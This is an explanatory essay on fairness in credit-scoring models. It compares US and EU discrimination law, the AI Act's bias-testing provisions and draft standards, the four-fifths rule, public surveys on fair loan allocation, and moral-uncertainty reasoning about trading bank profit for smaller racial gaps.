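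The conflict the lawyers describe is real, but it doesn't arise in every case. If a lender could narrow a gap only by setting a looser cut-off for Black applicants, the state couldn't sensibly require the lender to narrow it. But a lender can satisfy both laws if it finds an equally accurate model that ignores race and has a smaller gap, unless a court decides that comparing models by their racial effects counts as using race.

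### Reasons for a refusal

An American lender that turns down an applicant must normally tell her within 30 days and either give the specific reasons or tell her how to get them. The lender has to name the main factors that counted against her, such as a short credit history or high card balances, and can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Mistral 7B often produced the reason "Other", which a lender could not lawfully give as its only reason.

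The duty helps an applicant correct an error or improve her chances next time. It does little to expose discrimination, because a woman who learns that her employment record counted against her can't tell from the letter how often the same factor excluded other women.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law divides discrimination into direct and indirect, much as American law traditionally did. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral criterion that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A directive from 2000 applies these rules to race and ethnic origin, and one from 2004 applies them to sex. Both cover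 services such as loans, and national laws often protect other characteristics.

The European requirement that a practice be "necessary" serves the same purpose as the third step of the American test. The lender with the 18-point gap could hardly call its first model necessary if the second was just as accurate. But the burden of proof is different. Once a European claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the lender has to prove that it complied, while an American claimant has to identify a less discriminatory alternative herself.

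A 2004 EU directive banned different insurance premiums for men and women, but let countries make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exception, effective December 21, 2012, in *Test-Achats*, a case that a Belgian consumer association had brought. The court's reason was that an exception with no end date contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment, not that the statistics were wrong.

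After the *Test-Achats* ruling, insurers had to set prices without using sex, as a gender-blind credit model does. Under the European Commission's guidance, they could still use genuine risk factors that are correlated with sex, such as a car's engine size, so women and men may still pay different amounts on average. *Test-Achats* concerned insurance, but the directive's general ban on direct sex discrimination also applies to credit.

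In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found that the lender Svea Ekonomi had discriminated against a man who applied for credit to buy building materials online. The company's scoring system gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers, and also counted age and place of residence. The company refused him without looking into his own income or finances, although he had no record of missed payments. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal forbade the practice and set a fine of €100,000 to be paid if the company continued.

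The tribunal objected that the lender had judged the man by statistics about other people. As a general principle, that objection would apply to every credit score, for the reasons philosophers have given about treating people as individuals. The decision is easier to defend on the narrower ground that the statistics included gender and language. It also protected a man from Finland's linguistic majority, so it fits a symmetrical view of discrimination better than a theory about subordinated groups.

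European courts have also dealt with proxies. In a 2015 case from Bulgaria, an electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination, even against the shopkeeper who complained, who wasn't Roma, if the company had acted for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin. A lender that marks down a district because of its residents' ethnic origin would be in the same position, and would also break the CFPB's rule on intentional proxies. If the lender had no such motive, the inquiry would now end there under American credit rules, while a European court would also ask whether the policy was necessary.

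### Automated scores and the AI Act

European data protection law gives people a right that US federal law does not. A company generally may not use a purely automated process to make a decision that significantly affects someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to review the case and can challenge the result.

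SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that it fell outside this rule because it only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice disagreed, ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would owe the applicant an explanation, since the bank doesn't know how the score works and the agency could say it had made no decision. In 2025, in an Austrian case about a mobile phone contract, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how their data led to the result. A company might meet this duty by explaining how different data would have changed the result, and it doesn't have to hand over the algorithm.

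These rights concern the individual applicant, and a human reviewer who applied the same cut-off would leave the gap between groups unchanged. The EU's AI Act addresses the problem more directly. It classes systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, so developers will have to examine their training data for likely biases, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Lenders will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using such a system, and explain its role to people who ask about a decision. Lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2, 2027, and the Act leaves the details to technical standards.

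Testing a model for ethnic bias requires data on applicants' ethnic origin, which many European lenders don't have. Data protection law treats ethnic origin as sensitive and normally bars companies from processing it without explicit consent or another special justification. The Court of Justice has applied the same protection to information that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly, so guessing ethnic origin from surnames doesn't avoid the restriction. Sex isn't classed as sensitive, so a lender can test for a gender gap under the ordinary data protection rules.

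Article 4a, a new provision of the AI Act, allows companies to process sensitive data in order to detect and correct bias. The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, wouldn't do the job.
- The company limits access, protects the data with measures such as replacing names with codes, and restricts their reuse.
- It doesn't pass the data on to others.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their storage period ends.
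- It records why it needed them.

The original Act gave a similar permission to developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to others, including companies that only use a system, such as a bank that buys its credit model. Lenders don't have to use the permission, and those that do still need to obtain the data. An applicant may be reluctant to tell a bank her ethnic origin when it is about to decide on her loan.

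### Three questions for each system

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| May race or sex set the price? | No | No |
| May the lender use them to test the model? | Yes, though outside mortgages it usually has to infer race | Yes for sex; for ethnic origin, only under strict conditions |
| Must it justify unequal results? | For mortgages, yes; for other loans, not under the CFPB's rule, but some states require it | Yes |

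The United States and Europe give the same answer to the first question. That answer does some harm, often to women, and neither legal system does much to measure it. Lawmakers could reasonably accept this harm in exchange for a simple rule that everyone can understand and that doesn't depend on a lender's good faith.

European and American law have nearly opposite weaknesses on testing and justification. European lenders have to justify a gap between ethnic groups, but often neither they nor the person who wants to sue can measure it. American lenders that make personal loans have established methods for estimating the gap, and consultants who know how to reduce it, but federal credit rules have given them no reason to do either since July 2026.

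## Who should set the fairness standard

Neither American nor European law states how large a gap between groups is too large, or how much profit a lender must give up to narrow it. A court can settle these questions for one lender years later, but the lender needs an answer before it starts using a model. Other people therefore supply the fairness measures and the limits.

### Who fills the gap in practice

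At a large bank, the model-risk team, which checks each model independently of the people who built it, is usually the first to decide on a fairness standard. Its members know the model and its data better than any outsider. But they also work for the company that keeps the profit, and their main job is to stop the bank from losing money on bad forecasts. A few people in the field described to Upturn's interviewers a tolerance of 1–2% for lost performance, which companies had chosen for themselves.

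Outside auditors can compare a lender with others they have tested, but the lender usually pays them and can reject their advice, as Upstart did, citing a loss of accuracy. American regulators have mostly avoided setting a numerical fairness threshold for credit, perhaps partly because lenders would aim just above it. Auditors have therefore borrowed one from another field.

### The four-fifths rule

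In 1978 four US federal agencies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. If an employer selects one racial, ethnic or sex group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate, the agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 50% of the men who apply and 39% of the women has a ratio of 0.78, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

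The 80% threshold predates the federal guidelines. Biddle (2005), in *Adverse Impact and Test Validation*, traces it to a panel that advised California's fair employment agency in the early 1970s. Some members wanted a threshold of 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. They also wanted a measure that enforcement staff could calculate without a statistical test. The federal agencies later described the rule as a practical way to focus on serious differences, not a legal definition of discrimination.

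Credit regulation took its effects test from employment law, and auditors took the calculation from there too. Regulation B never adopted the four-fifths threshold, but lenders calculate the same adverse impact ratio. Relman Colfax used a stricter threshold of 0.90 for Upstart, which is no better justified than 0.80. In the study by Bhutta and colleagues, mortgage lenders approved 82% of Black applicants and 92% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.89. The industry as a whole would therefore pass at a threshold of 0.80 and narrowly fail at 0.90.

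No theory of fairness implies either number, and the ratio can rank lenders oddly:

| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in points | Ratio of approvals | Ratio of refusals, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 | 95% | 80% | 15 | 0.84 | 4.0 |
| Lender 2 | 50% | 39% | 11 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| Lender 3 | 10% | 7% | 3 | 0.70 | 1.03 |

Only Lender 1 passes, although it has the largest gap and refuses members of B four times as often as members of A. It passes because it approves nearly everybody, and a lender that does this will almost always pass.

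The ratio also ignores the number of applicants. Suppose a lender decides by tossing a coin, and 20 people apply from each of two groups. The ratio will fall below 0.8 more than 40% of the time. With a million applicants, a ratio of 0.85 could not plausibly be due to chance, but it would still pass the 0.8 threshold. Under the 1978 guidelines, agencies should also consider statistical significance and small numbers, which allows for both problems. Software often omits those qualifications. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) criticise popular fairness toolkits for reducing a body of law to this one ratio.

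The rule was designed to help a small staff decide which employers to look at first, and it is still reasonable for that purpose. A lender that treats 0.80 as proof of fairness is using the rule for something it wasn't designed to do.

### The European standard on bias

The EU's AI Act also leaves the details to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, which write technical standards at the European Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

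Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the first of these standards, on quality management, appeared in the Official Journal on October 14, 2026. In January, an earlier draft had failed to win enough support from national members and had drawn 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

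The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. It opened for public comment in October, and the German standards body lists an English version dated November in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It covers bias in data and bias that comes from the design of a model. Napolitano explains that a developer would have to:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.
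2. Choose a measure for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Fix the tolerance for error before running any tests.
4. Record all this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation.

The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing the system's real-world effects. It acknowledges that a system can't do best on every measure at once, and leaves the choice of measure to the developer.

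The choice of fairness measure could decide whether a model passes. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the lender that approves every high scorer satisfies predictive parity exactly and misses equal opportunity by about 38 points. One developer might choose predictive parity and pass, while another with an identical model might choose equal opportunity and fail. Fixing the tolerance in advance stops a developer from adjusting the limit to fit the result, but a developer who already knows roughly how the model behaves can still pick a measure the model is likely to pass.

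The European Commission could object when it reviews the final text. It told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its checklist requires standards to "leave no room for arbitrary choices". But a choice that the developer has to justify is not exactly arbitrary, and the Commission added that it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. If the choice between equal opportunity and predictive parity counts as technical content, no elected or publicly accountable body will make it.

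The European Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting. The Commission answers that, in a survey of the drafting committee, more than half of the experts represented civil society, public authorities or universities, or were independent. Of the 195 people eligible for the survey, 146 responded, and ETUC warns that the responses may not be representative. Outsiders can't easily check, because the committee's code of conduct forbids members to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in the Commission's conduct, but *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) urges more openness.

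The public can comment on the draft, but their comments may arrive too late to change the first version. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard with a positive result at the comment stage could skip the final vote, in which case the committee would deal with the comments in the next version.

Napolitano points out that developers will share the bias profile only with the authorities, and that most developers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. A rejected loan applicant would have no right to know which measure the developer chose. She could still sue for indirect discrimination, since the presumption concerns the AI Act and not equality law, but she would first have to suspect a problem.

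### What the public thinks

If experts and companies have no special authority over fairness, one alternative is to ask everyone else. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, did this for loans. They described two people who had each asked for $50,000 to start a business, and a loan officer who had only $50,000 to lend. Participants rated three ways to divide the money, from 1 (not fair at all) to 9 (completely fair):

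- Give everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate.
- Give each applicant half.
- Divide the money in proportion to their repayment rates.

With repayment rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split gives about $31,800 to the first applicant and $18,200 to the second. Each participant saw one of four pairs of rates: 55% and 50%, 70% and 40%, 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%.

In the first experiment, 200 Americans recruited online saw no information about race. They rated the proportional split fairer than equal shares for every pair. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the stronger applicant when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%, but not when the gap between the rates was larger.

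A second experiment with 1,800 people added that one man was Black and the other White. The proportional split was again the favourite, although it had no clear lead over equal shares when the rates were 55% and 50%. Race made a difference when participants compared the other two options:

| Repayment rates | White applicant has the higher rate | Black applicant has the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
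| 55% and 50% | Equal shares fairer | Equal shares fairer |
| 70% and 40% | Equal shares fairer | No significant difference |
| 90% and 10% | No significant difference | All to the stronger applicant fairer |
| 100% and 20% | No significant difference | All to the stronger applicant fairer |

Saxena and colleagues see some support here for affirmative action. The pattern fits that reading, but a significant result in only one column doesn't show that the two columns differ significantly.

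The researchers call the proportional split "calibrated fairness", which has little to do with calibration within groups. The experiment tested none of the group measures that lenders and auditors argue about. It also treated a loan as a prize to share. At repayment rates of 90% and 10%, the participants' favourite option lends $5,000 to someone who will almost certainly default, which is bad for the lender and probably for the borrower. Participants might have answered differently if the question had mentioned what happens to people who can't repay.

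Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked more directly about favouring a group. Of the 1,193 US residents in their final sample, 598 read about software that helps companies choose whom to interview, and 595 read about software that helps courts decide on bail. The study did not cover loans. Some participants read that, among similar people, the software favoured historically marginalised groups ("affirmative"). Others read that it favoured historically privileged groups ("discriminatory") or treated everyone equally ("fair"), and a control group read nothing about how it treated different groups. All participants rated how fair and objective the software was, and how much they trusted and supported it.

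Participants rated the fair version higher than both the affirmative and the discriminatory versions on every measure, in hiring and in bail. People of different politics and races agreed about the fair version but disagreed about the affirmative one. In hiring, the affirmative version was rated higher than the discriminatory version overall, and more liberal participants trusted and supported it more. In bail, participants on average rated the affirmative version as badly as the discriminatory one, but those who weren't White rated it higher than White participants did.

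Lima and colleagues suspected that these disagreements came from different beliefs about who is marginalised, and liberal participants did name more groups. Yet telling people beforehand that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust did not significantly change their ratings. A bank may therefore not win over critics of a looser cut-off by explaining the history of redlining.

It is unclear which result would carry over to lending. Job applicants compete for one place, while a bank can often approve everyone who qualifies, just as a court can grant bail to everyone who qualifies. But people may see a loan as an opportunity, like a job. Lima and colleagues also cite studies in which people preferred equal error rates for software that predicts child maltreatment or helps with bail decisions, so opinion seems to depend on the setting. Neither study covered a lender that picks the fairer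 of two equally accurate models without using race in any decision. That approach might well have been more popular than the affirmative software.

### What a survey can justify

Surveys are good evidence of what people believe and how they would react to a policy. They can reveal broad agreement, for example that software should not favour privileged groups. They can also show a lender that its customers do not share its idea of fairness. It is less clear whether they can justify a rule to someone who disagrees with it.

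Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, examine three methods of aligning AI with human values: crowdsourced moral opinion, training on human feedback, and written principles that developers give to a model. They argue that none of these gives people a good reason to accept a system's output on a morally controversial question. Such a reason could be epistemic, meaning that the method is likely to find the right answer, or political, meaning that the method has legitimate authority even over people who think the answer is wrong.

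The epistemic reason for relying on majority opinion would be strong if moral opinion worked like guessing the weight of an ox. If 1,000 people judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each has a 45% chance, the majority is wrong almost as reliably. Weighing the ox would show whether the crowd was right, but there is no equivalent test of whether a gap in loan approval rates is fair.

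The political reason fails because the 1,800 people who rated loan decisions in the survey, for 20 cents each, did not represent anyone and bore none of the consequences. Unlike in an election, a refused applicant had no vote and can't campaign to reverse the result. The same objection applies when a bank uses a general language model, because the developer shaped the model's behaviour partly through the judgements of paid raters. Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority applicants slightly more often, though no public body had decided that it should.

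This criticism is convincing against surveys as a source of authority, but weaker against surveys as evidence. A legislator or regulator could read them before deciding, as they read economic studies. Schuster and Kilov's standard is also demanding, and it would be hard for many ordinary credit rules to meet.

### One per cent of a bank's profit

Suppose a bank earns $50 million a year from personal loans, and its refusal rate is 12 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for White applicants. A different model, which doesn't use race, would cut the gap to 8 points and lower profit by 1%, or $500,000. If 20,000 Black people apply each year and the whole change comes from approving more of them, the bank makes 800 extra loans at an average cost of $625 each in lost profit. Suppose 680 of these borrowers repay and 120 default. Should the bank switch models?

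One approach is to look for the correct moral view and follow it. Eidelson's theory of patterned inequality would support the switch, provided that the 680 loans do at least as much good as the 120 defaults do harm. Someone who holds the symmetrical view might object to choosing a model for its effect on one race. On this approach, the decision belongs to whoever reasons best about ethics, which in practice might mean the bank's directors with advice from philosophers. An advantage of this approach is that it allows for a popular rule being wrong. But the directors can't show their critics that their view is correct, and even if it is, that wouldn't by itself entitle them to impose it on shareholders and applicants who reasonably disagree.

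Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, therefore proposes looking for fair principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs. One of several methods he considers is to look for an overlapping consensus, a principle that people with different outlooks accept for their own reasons. Most people could probably agree that a bank shouldn't refuse one group more often for no benefit. That principle would settle the matter if the new model cost nothing, but it is little help when the cost is $500,000.

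Another is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Someone who might turn out to be a shareholder, a current borrower or one of the 800 would probably accept a 1% loss spread over many shareholders in return for 680 useful loans. However, Rawls gives priority to the worst off, who might be among the 120 who default. The answer then depends on how badly a default hurts them, which the bank could investigate. Because the agreement is hypothetical, someone at the bank or a regulator has to work out what people would accept, and may unconsciously favor what suits the institution.

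Gabriel also discusses social choice, which combines people's actual views by a fair method such as voting. This points towards letting a legislature, or a regulator answerable to it, decide how much profit lenders must give up. The decision's authority comes from the procedure, since people who think 1% is too much or too little had an equal say in choosing the lawmakers and can try to change the rule later. A rule that binds all lenders also protects the bank from competitors who would otherwise keep the extra 1%.

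A number like this is best settled through politics, because the moral arguments leave a wide range of reasonable answers and everyone needs to know which one applies. The result can still be unfair, since a majority can neglect a minority's interests, which is why constitutions and courts limit what it may do. Public consultation doesn't guarantee that objections will change a rule either. The CFPB adopted its 2026 credit rule unchanged after receiving mostly hostile comments. The biggest difficulty for the bank is that lawmakers haven't set the number.

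The directors must therefore decide while unsure which moral view is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend weighing each view by how likely it is to be true and by how much is at stake if it is. Let c be the directors' confidence that the bank has a duty to narrow the gap. Suppose that neglecting a real duty would be a wrong of size 10, and that giving up the money without a duty would wrong the shareholders by 2. The expected wrongs are

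keep the old model: 10c

switch: 2(1 − c)

Switching is better whenever c is above one-sixth, so directors who doubt that they have the duty should often switch anyway. But if choosing a model for its racial effects would be a wrong of size 10, they should switch only if c is above one-half. There is no agreed way to measure such different wrongs on one scale, and a shareholder who rejects the directors' numbers has little reason to accept the result.

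The directors could reduce the risk by adopting the new model for a year, telling shareholders and the public what it is expected to cost, and tracking whether the 800 borrowers repay. If far more than 120 default, the directors can go back to the old model, although that won't repair the credit records of the people who defaulted.
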